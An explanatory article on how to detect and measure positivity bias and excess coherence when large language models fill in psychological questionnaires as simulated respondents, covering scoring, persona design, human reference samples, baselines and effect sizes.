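# Positivity and Internal-Coherence Bias in Questionnaire Answers Generated by Large Language Models

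## Questionnaires, simulated respondents and the two biases

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in psychological questionnaires. A researcher gives the model a description of a person and a list of statements, and the model returns a rating for each statement. Each set of answers is called a simulated respondent, and thousands can be collected in an afternoon. Compared with real respondents, simulated ones often lean towards answers that society approves of (positivity bias) and give answers that fit together more neatly than people's answers to the same statements do (excess coherence). Both faults are hard to see in a single completed questionnaire. Excess coherence can even be mistaken for quality, because psychologists normally take consistent answers as a sign that a questionnaire works.

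### How a scale turns answers into a score

A personality or motivation scale measures something that nobody can observe directly. To measure persistence, for example, a researcher writes statements that a persistent person would tend to endorse and infers the trait from the answers. Each statement is a rating item, also called a Likert item, with ordered options such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Longer questionnaires group their items into subscales, and a respondent's score on a subscale is usually the mean of the answers to that subscale's items (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026). Their paper, *Plausible but Not Valid*, audits 37 language models on a survey of Lithuanian employees. The survey includes the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, which has 17 items in three subscales: vigour, dedication and absorption.

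Researchers can infer a trait from questionnaire answers because, if a group of items reflects one trait, people who agree strongly with one item should tend to agree with the rest. The pattern is never perfect, since answers to each item also depend on something specific to that item. Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of a scale's reliability, depends on how strongly the items vary together.

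Agreeing with some items counts against the trait being measured. For example, "I give up easily" is a reverse-keyed item on a persistence scale, so the researcher has to reverse the answer before averaging. On a 1 to 5 scale, the scored answer is 6 minus the raw answer, so a 5 becomes a 1. This step can change results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) revised their scoring for *Probable but Not Valid*, the follow-up to their audit, to reverse the models' answers to the 13 reverse-keyed items among the 68. The main conclusion held, but the ranking of the models changed.

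Reverse-keyed items guard against distortion from people who agree with everything. Such a person gains points on the ordinary items and loses them on the reversed ones. In the Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used personality questionnaire, every scale has equal numbers of both kinds, so the two effects cancel in the score, as *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* points out. However, reversed items also make people's answers less consistent with one another. Carelessness explains only some of this. In *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025), Elek, Cígler and colleagues give the example of a person of average height, who can sensibly disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". A statistical model that treats the two statements as exact opposites will count that person as inconsistent.

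### Personality and motivation

The most common personality scales measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). These traits have a socially preferred end. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), the researcher Aadesh Salecha describes the favourable profile as more extraverted, conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic.

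Many motivation scales come from self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in the 1980s. The theory arranges motives along a range from intrinsic motivation, doing something for the satisfaction it brings, to amotivation. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes amotivation as a state in which people have no intention to act and either do nothing or go through the motions. Motives that depend on rewards, guilt or a sense that the activity matters fall between the two. *Designing for Sustained Motivation* (2024) gives "I do X because I might get a reward" as a typical item for external control and "I do X because it's important to me" for a more autonomous motive. The Academic Motivation Scale covers the range with 28 items in seven subscales, three of which measure types of intrinsic motivation, according to *Extracting relevant structures from self-determination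 theory questionnaires via Information Bottleneck method* (2018).

An item's keying does not determine whether agreeing with it is favourable. "I often feel anxious" is forward-keyed on a neuroticism scale, yet agreeing with it is unflattering. The same is true of every item on an amotivation subscale. Researchers looking for positivity bias therefore have to decide which end of each scale is favourable.

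### A model as itself and a model as many people

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons researchers give questionnaires to language models. Some want to assess the model itself. Others want it to stand in for people, so they tell it to answer as a persona, which is a description of a particular person, and repeat this with many personas to build a sample.

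In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o both with and without personas, using a 24-item yes-or-no personality test. They first gave it the test 100 times with no persona. Then they had it write descriptions of 826 students at Spanish universities, matched in age and gender to a real sample, and answer as each one. The model's answers without a persona were a poor guide to its answers as the students. On the Spanish version's extraversion scale, which runs from 0 to 6, it averaged 3.60 without a persona and 2.21 as the students, while the real students averaged 4.56.

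"Bias" means different things for a simulated sample and for a model answering as itself. A simulated sample can be compared with real people of the kind that its personas describe. A model answering as itself does not belong to any such population, and nobody has an independent record of how extraverted GPT-4o is. Salecha and colleagues therefore compared models with themselves, and found that the answers became more favourable when models were given many questions together instead of one at a time. This is evidence of bias in the models' self-descriptions, but it does not establish how far a sample of personas will be from a human average.

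Asking one model the same question repeatedly does not produce a sample of people. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on moral values 1,000 times. The variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of people from 19 populations, depending on the moral domain. They point out that this procedure is like asking one participant the same question repeatedly. The variation reflects the model's uncertainty about its answer, whereas psychologists usually want to know how people differ.

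### Where simulated samples came from

The idea of simulating respondents with language models took hold around 2023, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trace it through several early papers. Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon samples", in which GPT-3 answered political questions based on demographic profiles. Horton treated models as economic agents, Aher and colleagues reran classic experiments such as Milgram's obedience study, and Dillion and colleagues proposed models as substitutes for participants in moral psychology. Most of this work checked single questions or the overall direction of an effect. Such checks cannot detect excess coherence, which lies in the relations between answers.

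Low cost is a large part of the appeal of simulated respondents. By October 2026 Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could obtain 1,400 completed 68-item questionnaires for $1.27 in total, using a new class of models that return a probability for each point on the rating scale. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) list other reasons to use them, which are testing educational interventions before trying them on students, filling out sparse datasets and representing groups that are hard to recruit. Ferreira and colleagues were interested in using them to draft questionnaires, since pilot testing is slow and expensive. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used simulated answers to build an entirely new scale, and only afterwards collected human data to check whether the scale's structure held. Building a scale this way depends heavily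 on the simulated answers being correctly related to one another, so it is highly vulnerable to excess coherence.

### What the two biases are, and what they are not

Positivity bias is a shift of answers towards the socially favourable end of the scale, compared with a human reference sample. It is close to what psychologists call socially desirable responding, which means answering to look good instead of describing oneself accurately. The older term implies a reason for the shift, which positivity bias does not.

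Excess coherence means that a simulated respondent's answers agree with each other more than human answers to the same items do. It can occur within a scale, when answers to its items are too closely related, or between scales, when traits that human respondents distinguish, such as persistence and interest, rise and fall together.

Three other patterns are easy to confuse with these. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Midpoint answering is overuse of the middle option. Compressed spread means answers vary less than human answers do, across respondents or items. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* (Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne, 2013) distinguishes social desirability, which depends on an item's content, from acquiescence and a preference for extreme or moderate options, which do not.

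An invented example shows the differences. A student and a simulated respondent answer six items on a 1 to 5 scale, three about persistence and three about interest. An R marks the reverse-keyed items.

| Item | Subscale | Person: raw | Person: scored | Simulated: raw | Simulated: scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I finish what I start | Persistence | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I keep going when a task is dull | Persistence | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
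| I give up easily (R) | Persistence | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| I enjoy finding out how things work | Interest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| I read about my subject in my free time | Interest | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| My coursework bores me (R) | Interest | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | | | 3.33 | | 4.17 |

The simulated respondent scores 0.83 points higher than the student. Acquiescence cannot explain this, because the simulated respondent disagrees with both reverse-keyed items. Someone who ticked 4 on every item would score 4 on four items and 2 on the two reverse-keyed ones, for a mean of 3.33, the same as the student's. Someone who ticked 3 throughout would average 3.00.

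The student's scored answers also vary more, running from 2 to 5, while the simulated ones run only from 4 to 5. The student's answers are mixed but make sense together, describing someone who likes working things out, finds the coursework boring and tends to drop dull tasks. The simulated answers describe a good student in every line. Still, one row of answers can only hint at excess coherence, since some real students would answer that way too. Testing for it means checking, over many respondents, whether one answer predicts the others better in simulated data than it does among people.

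Coherence and spread can also vary independently. If each respondent gives the same scored answer to all six items, but some give all 1s, some all 3s and some all 5s, the spread across respondents is wide and the coherence is total. If every answer is a 4 apart from an occasional random 3 or 5, the spread is tiny and the items hardly correlate.

Real data confirm that the patterns need separate checks. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit of 37 models, acquiescence was only slightly above the human level, but the share of midpoint answers was 17 percentage points higher than among people. A typical simulated respondent's answers also varied less across items, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points against 1.19 for a person. The models' average answer was 0.49 points *lower* than the human average. That figure does not directly measure favourability, because it pools flattering items with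 items about counterproductive behaviour at work, and the prompt had told the models not to adjust their answers for social desirability. But it is a good reason not to assume that every simulated sample will average higher than a human one.

### From two respondents to two samples

In a second invented example, a study compares a sample of people with a sample of simulated respondents on a motivation scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score is more favourable. The people average 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the simulated respondents average 4.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of the people score between 2.6 and 4.2, and about two thirds of the simulated respondents score between 3.7 and 4.5.

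The gap of 0.7 points suggests positivity bias, provided that the two groups are comparable. The halved standard deviation is compressed spread. Excess coherence can't be detected from these four numbers; that requires the answers to individual items. The numbers describe scale scores, which average the items together, and a standard deviation of 0.4 is compatible with items that agree closely or barely at all.

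The human figures are also an imperfect measure of motivation, because people flatter themselves on questionnaires. The test that Ferreira and colleagues used includes a "Lie" scale, which picks up implausibly virtuous self-descriptions. Scored so that 6 is the most virtuous, the real students averaged about 2.7 and the simulated students about 5.4, so the real students flattered themselves too, though far less. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge that the employees in their own reference data may also overrate their performance at work, and the survey offers no way to tell by how much.

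Suppose the people in the invented sample overstate their motivation by 0.3 points, so that candid answers would average 3.1. A simulated sample with a mean of 3.4 would then match the human mean exactly and repeat the exaggeration. One with a mean of 3.1 would be closer to the truth but would look biased downwards when compared with the human sample.

Coherence poses a similar problem, because human error makes human answers less consistent. Van Sonderen and colleagues examined a fatigue questionnaire completed by 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease. On one pair of opposed items, "Physically I feel only able to do a little" and "Physically I can take on a lot", 4.4% of the patients gave answers at least three points apart after reverse scoring. Most of those were probably slips. A simulated respondent that made no such slips would be more coherent than people without misdescribing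 anyone's fatigue. It would still be a poor substitute for people in a study of how the questionnaire performs in practice, because the researcher also needs to know about the slips.

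## Setting up a fair comparison with human answers

In the invented example, simulated respondents average 4.1 on a motivation scale and people average 3.4. Before attributing the gap to the model, a researcher has to rule out other differences that can change the answers. The personas may describe different people from those who filled in the questionnaire, or the model may have been given a translated questionnaire or an extra instruction.

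The audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė is a useful example because they varied many of these choices one at a time. Their human data come from 263 employees of Lithuanian businesses who, in March and April 2020, answered 68 items on attitudes to change, work engagement and work performance. They picked 100 of these people, keeping the proportions of men and women and of managers and non-managers, and had each of 37 models answer as each of the 100. The models were given a profile of each person but none of that person's answers.

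They then scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the human data. How often respondents choose each option and the correlations between items each count for 25% of the score. Cronbach's alpha on one scale and the estimated pathway from attitudes through engagement to performance each count for 20%. Differences between groups, such as managers and non-managers, count for 10%.

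### Choosing the human reference

The best human answers to compare against are those of the people the personas describe. If each persona describes a particular person in the human sample, a gap between the average human and simulated answers can't come from differences in age, job or education. The researcher can also check whether each persona's answers resemble those of the person it describes.

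That check is easy to get wrong because many people answer close to the average, so a prediction can look accurate even if it ignores the person and gives each item's average human answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested such predictions on four public datasets. The averages were more accurate than the language models on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point accuracy scales. To find out whether a model can tell people apart, researchers should correlate simulated and real answers across people, separately for each item. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports both these correlations and correlations across each person's answers. The second kind can be high even if the model only identifies which items most people agree with.

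Having people answer the same questions twice also helps, because people are not perfectly consistent. In Twin-2K-500, one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues used, participants repeated some questions after about four weeks. About 61% of the variance in their departures from the item averages was stable over that time, so a simulation can't be faulted for failing to predict the other 39%.

Researchers often can't match each simulated respondent to a particular person, so they recruit people with a similar mix of backgrounds instead. For most of the studies in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, the researchers requested a representative sample of about 300 people in the United Kingdom. They gave each simulated respondent a set of demographic details and queried the model separately for each one, so that nothing carried over between respondents.

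A matched sample supports comparisons of averages, spreads and correlations, but the two groups can still differ on unmatched characteristics. In the Lithuanian data, for example, managers and non-managers differed by 0.46 human SDs on average across the scales. A difference of that size would be 0.37 points on the invented motivation scale, where the human SD is 0.8. If managers were the more motivated group, and all the personas were managers but only a third of the people were, the simulated average would be about 0.25 points higher even without any bias, which is more than a third of the gap in the example.

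Published norms, the averages and standard deviations that test developers report for a scale, are the easiest human reference to obtain. They often come from another year or country, and they rarely include answers to individual items, so researchers cannot use them to detect excess coherence. Even studies with their own human data sometimes have to borrow a figure. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey, but had to measure the consistency of people's answers over time from a 2006–08 panel whose members answered two years apart. Some of those people will have changed their minds in between, so the figure understates how reliably people answer.

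Human samples also have sampling error. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used 85 people who had completed two scales, one on belief in a just world and one on gut feelings about racial groups. When Cummins repeatedly split these people into halves, the correlation between the scales typically differed by 0.24 between halves. The correlation in the simulated samples typically differed from the human correlation by 0.26. With a human sample this small, a typical simulation was about as far off as a second group of people would have been. Bang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with hundreds of respondents, and the two human groups' average correlations between opinions on unrelated issues were within about 8% of each other.

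Estimating an average takes fewer people than estimating a correlation. With 85 people, the human average in the invented example would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points, so a gap of 0.7 points would be easy to detect.

### What the persona discloses

A bare persona leaves the model to fill in the person from its general expectations. A detailed one gives the model more to work with, but also more to overinterpret. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė disclosed the profiles in steps:

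| Step | What the model learns about the person | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | A Lithuanian employee, with no further details | about 0.52 |
| C1 | Gender and age | 0.67 |
| C2 | Also role and education | 0.61 |
| C3 | Also time in the organisation and the role, sector, size of the organisation, and ratings of how intense and how personally relevant recent changes at work were | 0.70 |
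| C4 | Also a description of those changes | 0.70 |

More detail did not always help, since adding role and education lowered the average score. The effect of the full C3 profile also varied widely between models. Compared with no profile, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 0.61 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.02. When the researchers rewrote the list of fields as a paragraph, which also dropped some of the context, the ranking of the models changed considerably (the rank correlation was 0.51).

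A single suggestive field in a persona can largely determine a model's answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran the item "I don't like changes" repeatedly with 30 of the personas. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the real employees. They correlated much more strongly (−0.72) with the rating of how personally relevant the changes were, whereas among the real employees that correlation was only −0.14. The models apparently inferred dislike of change from a low relevance rating.

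Richer personas do carry some information about individuals. In one of their datasets, Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation in people's deviations from the item averages a model could predict. The model predicted 0.10% of this variation with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys. A simple regression on the same records predicted 9.00%, although it also learned from other people's answers to each item. The records therefore held more information than the model extracted from them.

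The opposite danger is a persona that already contains the answer. Miranda and Balbi (2025), in *Simulating Public Opinion*, built personas from an American election survey and included political attitudes and moral values as well as demographics, reasoning that demographics alone often give too little information about a person's opinions. That is reasonable for predicting opinions on other topics. But if a persona says that someone "never gives up" and the questionnaire has an item on persistence, the model only has to paraphrase the persona. Its answers will look accurate and coherent, but the researcher will learn little about how the model fills in what it was not told.

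### Instructions, layout and language

The simplest way to keep the comparison fair is to give the model the same instructions that people received. In their standard prompt, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė added instructions to use the full range of the scale and not to adjust for social desirability, because several models had kept to the middle option in pilot runs without these additions. This makes sense for their purpose, but we can't tell from their results how favourable the answers would have been under the plain instructions. Someone measuring positivity bias should run the plain instructions first and treat any such addition as a separate condition. The researchers also withheld their hypotheses and the names of the traits, since a model could have inferred from either what pattern to produce.

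Wording that would make no difference to a person can change a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A result from a single prompt may therefore be specific to that prompt. Running a few paraphrases on a small set of personas is an easy way to check.

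The researcher also has to decide how much of the questionnaire to send at once. Sending all the items together costs less and lets earlier answers influence later ones, as they do when a person fills in a form. It also lets the model see every item before it answers any, and make the answers match. Sending each item separately prevents this, but it takes many more requests, and the model has to fill in the details of the person again for each item from the same short profile.

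Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared three layouts with five models and 30 personas: one request for everything, one per questionnaire, and one for each of the 12 subscales. Compared with the single request, splitting by questionnaire shifted scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model, and splitting by subscale shifted them by 0.28 to 1.26. For Claude Opus 4.7, splitting by subscale made slightly less difference than splitting by questionnaire. The standard deviations measure how much the shift varied between personas, so a small shift that affects every persona equally can look large. The figures therefore show that layout matters, but not how many scale points the scores moved or which layout produces answers closest to people's. Comparing layouts can still help explain why answers agree too well.

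Language raises a similar problem. Testing in English suits the models, which have learned mostly from English text, but the people in the reference sample may have answered in another language. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used Lithuanian for their main comparison, then repeated it in English with 30 personas. The average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points between languages, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. The shift ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 across individual models. The employees were not given an English version, so the data can't separate a fault in the models from an ordinary effect of translation. In the invented example, a shift of 0.26 could account for over a third of the gap. It is therefore safest to test the models in the language the people used.

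### Temperature and repeated answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At zero it nearly always gives its top choice. Low temperatures make results easier to reproduce, while high temperatures make answers more varied and more often unusable.

The evidence on how much temperature matters is mixed. Cummins ran GPT-3.5 at four temperatures with everything else fixed. The correlation between the two scales, which was 0.26 among people, was 0.17, 0.00, 0.24 and −0.18 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. A correlation based on 85 respondents has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so chance may explain much of this variation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found no clear effect on their similarity score. Two of their five models did not use the temperature setting, yet their scores still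 varied by 0.08 and 0.12 over six runs. Scores from the three models that did use it varied by 0.03, 0.10 and 0.15. With only 30 personas per run, a modest effect would have been indistinguishable from random variation.

Raising the temperature to get a more human spread of answers is a mistake, because it makes each simulated person less consistent rather than making the simulated people differ more from one another. Bang and colleagues tested the usual ways of adding variety, including higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotyped answers, and life stories. With the open model Qwen, the consistency of a simulated person's answers fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level over ten days.

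If a researcher runs 100 personas 20 times each, the 2,000 completed questionnaires still come from only 100 simulated people. The more similar the repeats are, the less they add. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variance in scores that lies between personas rather than between runs of the same persona. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 30 personas 20 times each and obtained usable figures for 30 models. The median correlation was 0.87, and the range was 0.52 to 0.93.

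For estimating an average, the number of independent respondents that *n* personas with *k* runs each are worth is

*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the intraclass correlation. With 100 personas, 20 runs and a correlation of 0.87, the 2,000 questionnaires are worth about 114 respondents. In the invented example, where the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average is therefore about 0.037. Treating every questionnaire as a new person would give 0.009, and trivial differences would then look statistically significant.

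Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compare the models' consistency with a figure of 0.78 for people, which 22 of the 30 models reached or exceeded. This doesn't mean that the simulated respondents were better than people, because the human figure pools published studies in which people answered again after some time, whereas the models received the same prompt again with no time in between. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. GPT-5.4 mini gave the answer 2 to "I don't like changes" in 552 of 560 runs. Its average was close to the human one, but its answers showed almost none of the variation found among people.

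These high figures are compatible with the low ones for Qwen because Bang and colleagues looked at single items, while Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė looked at scale scores, in which random variation partly averages out. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also ran their models without the added variety, and one version of Qwen still reached only 0.60.

People normally answer a questionnaire once, so the main comparison should use one run per persona. Averaging several runs would remove random variation from the simulated answers but not from the human ones, making the simulated answers look more compressed and more coherent than they are. Repeated runs on a small subset are enough to measure this variation.

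### What a similarity score means

MiniMax M3 had the highest similarity score of the 37 models, 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing language models only with each other shows which ranks first, but not how good its score is, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored other sets of answers in the same way. One set was the real answers of the 100 people the models were imitating, scored against the answers of all 263 people. Others were statistical baselines, which are artificial answers drawn from a simple model of human data without using a language model.

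The most informative baseline is a Gaussian copula. It uses only how often people chose each option on each item and how strongly the answers to different items correlate, not the wording of the items. To create a respondent, it draws one random number per item, so that the numbers for related items tend to be high or low together. It then turns each number into an answer. Suppose 20% of people chose 1 or 2 on an item, 30% chose 3, 35% chose 4 and 15% chose 5. A number at the 60th percentile becomes a 4, because the 4s cover the 50th to the 85th percentile.

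| Answers scored | Options chosen | Correlations | Alpha | Pathway | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.990 | 0.707 | 0.672 | 0.886 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.970 | 0.722 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.520 | 0.814 |
| Each item drawn separately from human answers | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.097 | 0.667 | 0.395 | 0.444 |

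The best language model did about as well as the copula, which reproduces the frequencies and correlations of the human answers without reading the questions. Without the copula for comparison, the model's score would have looked like evidence that it understood Lithuanian employees, but any method that reproduces those frequencies and correlations can get much of that score. Checking frequencies alone would be misleading too, because answers drawn separately for each item (bottom row) match the human frequencies almost perfectly but have no meaningful structure.

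The copula has an advantage over the models because it was fitted to people's answers to these same items, while the models were given only profiles. It cannot be built without human data. The scoring also favors it, because the 163 people whose answers it was fitted to are among the 263 in the reference. The real answers of the 100 people benefit in the same way. The copula is therefore better used as a benchmark than as a competing method.

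The ranking also depends on the weights. If only correlations and alpha count, the best model and the copula tie at 0.89. If the weights favour the pathway and group differences, the best model leads by 0.80 to 0.70. Part of that lead is probably due to chance, because MiniMax M3 scored higher on the pathway than the real people. This was possible because an estimate from 100 people differs by chance from the estimate from all 263. A perfect simulation of those 100 people would have scored 0.707 on the pathway, and with that score MiniMax M3's total would fall to about 0.76.

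Simulated answers can also get a good total score and still be easy to recognise as artificial. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained simple classifiers to separate simulated respondents from people. For a typical model, the classifiers could pick out the simulated respondent from a pair of one simulated and one real about 99% of the time, but they could not do this with the copula's answers.

Other studies have used different baselines, with less uniform results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The models at best tied with the table on American attitudes, and they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on a survey of values in 63 countries. Miranda and Balbi compared a language model with a random forest, a standard prediction method trained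 on other respondents. The two predicted individuals about equally well, and the language model came closer to the overall distribution of opinions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) used baselines that predict answers from how similar the questions are in meaning, and the language models generally did better. A model can easily beat a weak baseline, so a study should include the strongest one that its human data allow.

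### What to fix before generating any answers

So many choices give a researcher many chances to find a favorable result. Cummins generated simulated samples with 252 defensible combinations of model, temperature, persona detail and layout. The correlation between the two scales ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Cummins then chose the combination that best matched one half of the human sample. Its correlation differed from the human one by only 0.003 in that half, but by 0.381 in the other. The match held up much better in a similar exercise with 500 respondents to a political survey, so the size of the human sample matters too.

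Settling the following points in advance removes most of this freedom:

- Write down what the simulated answers are for, which statistic will decide whether they are good enough, and what value it has to reach.
- Choose the human reference, get the answers to individual items, and measure how much two halves of the human sample differ from each other.
- List the facts that each persona will contain, and remove any that nearly answer an item.
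- Use the instructions, item order and language that the people had. Prepare a few paraphrases as a check.
- Decide whether to send the items together or in parts, and how to treat refusals and incomplete answers. In one of the combinations that Cummins tried, only 21% of the simulated respondents were usable.
- Record the exact model version, prompts, temperature and reasoning setting, and keep the raw output. Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna (2026), in *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, count changes of model version among the uncertainties that AI adds to measurement.
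- Plan one run per persona for the main comparison, with repeats on a subset.
- Choose the baselines and any weights, and score every sample at the same size. In the Lithuanian data, the copula's score on the first three components rose from 0.69 with 10 respondents to 0.81 with 100.
- If the prompt or settings need tuning, tune them on one part of the human data and report the result on the other.

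## Measuring how far the answers lean towards the favourable end

Once the comparison with people is fair, measuring positivity bias starts with subtracting the human score from the model's, which in the invented example gives a gap of 0.7 points (4.1 − 3.4). The researcher then has to choose a sensible unit for the gap and find out whether it reflects a tendency to give favourable answers, a tendency to agree, or something else.

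### The gap in human standard deviations

Whether a gap of 0.7 points is large depends on how much people's scores vary. Dividing the gap by the human SD accounts for this. The result is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.88, so the average simulated respondent scores 0.88 human SDs above the average person. If people's scores are roughly normally distributed, this is higher than about 81% of people's scores.

Many statistics programs report Cohen's *d* instead, which divides the gap by a standard deviation pooled from both groups. For two groups of equal size, the pooled value is √((0.8² + 0.4²) / 2) = 0.63, and the effect size becomes 1.11. The averages haven't changed, and the effect size is larger only because the simulated respondents' answers vary less than the human ones. Pooling also gives more weight to the larger group, and simulated respondents cost almost nothing to add. With 100 people and 1,000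 simulated respondents, the pooled value falls to 0.45 and the effect size rises to 1.55. Dividing by the human SD keeps the narrower spread of simulated answers, which needs to be measured separately, out of the estimate of positivity bias.

The estimate also needs a margin of error. With 100 people and 100 simulated respondents, the margin is about 0.18 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.09 human SDs.

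The researcher should reverse the sign of the gap on scales where the low end is favourable, such as neuroticism and amotivation, before averaging across scales. Scales also differ in how far a simulated sample can score above the human average. On a 1 to 5 scale, it can score up to 1.6 points higher if people average 3.4, but only 0.4 points higher if they average 4.6, so a small gap in the second case is weak evidence that the bias is small.

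### Which items moved

If simulated respondents lean towards favourable answers, their agreement should rise most on the most socially desirable statements, fall on undesirable ones, and barely change on neutral ones. Checking this requires a desirability rating for each statement, obtained separately from the answers being tested.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated 100 personality statements 30 times, in random order, on how desirable each would be in an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). "Respect others" averaged 9.00, "Don't talk a lot" 4.98 and "Cut others to pieces" 1.00. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.99. Both models also rated 100 adjectives that already had human ratings, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95.

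That is good evidence that models can identify what people approve of, at least in English. But adjectives are simpler than whole statements, and the two raters were also among the models whose answers the study later tested. Ratings from people similar to the human sample are safer. Okada and colleagues advise collecting new ratings for a new language or culture.

The table below uses five of their statements and ratings. The average answers are invented, use a 1 to 5 scale, and are not reverse-scored.

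| Statement | Desirability (1–9) | People | Simulated | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks successfully | 9.00 | 3.9 | 4.5 | +0.6 |
| Get chores done right away | 8.07 | 3.2 | 3.7 | +0.5 |
| Don't talk a lot | 4.98 | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 |
| Need a push to get started | 2.78 | 2.9 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Find it difficult to get down to work | 1.95 | 2.8 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

The average shift is only 0.14 points, because the rises and falls largely cancel. Fitting a straight line to the five shifts is more informative:

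shift = 0.09 + 0.13 × (desirability − 5)

The slope measures favourability, with each extra point of desirability adding 0.13 points to the shift. The constant, 0.09, is the expected shift on a neutral statement, and a positive value suggests a slight tendency to agree regardless of content. A real analysis would need dozens of statements, because with only five, one oddly worded statement can distort the slope.

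Overuse of the midpoint can hide a favourable slope. People tend to agree with desirable statements and disagree with undesirable ones. If a model differs from people only in answering closer to 3, its averages are lower than theirs on desirable statements and higher on undesirable ones, which makes the slope negative. If the model also leans towards favourable answers, the two effects partly cancel. Comparing statements that differ in desirability but have similar human averages can reduce this problem.

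### Showing more questions at once

The best-known evidence of positivity bias in language models comes from an experiment on models answering as themselves. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of questions per prompt from one to 20. They started a new session for each prompt, so the model could not see its earlier answers, and ran each condition 30 times.

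GPT-4's answers became more favourable on all five traits as the batches grew. Scores run from 1 to 5:

| Trait | One question at a time | 20 at a time | Favourable shift in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The other models moved in the same direction, though by very different amounts. This comparison is between one question and ten at a time, averaged over the five traits:

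| Model | Shift in points | Shift in human SDs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 (an early OpenAI model) | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Salecha and colleagues suspected that the models were recognising a personality test. When shown five random questions from the questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, even with only one question per prompt, made its answers more favourable by about as much as showing it five questions did.

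The shift was about as large with paraphrased items, so it did not depend on memorised wording. Shuffling the questions made little difference, and the shift persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

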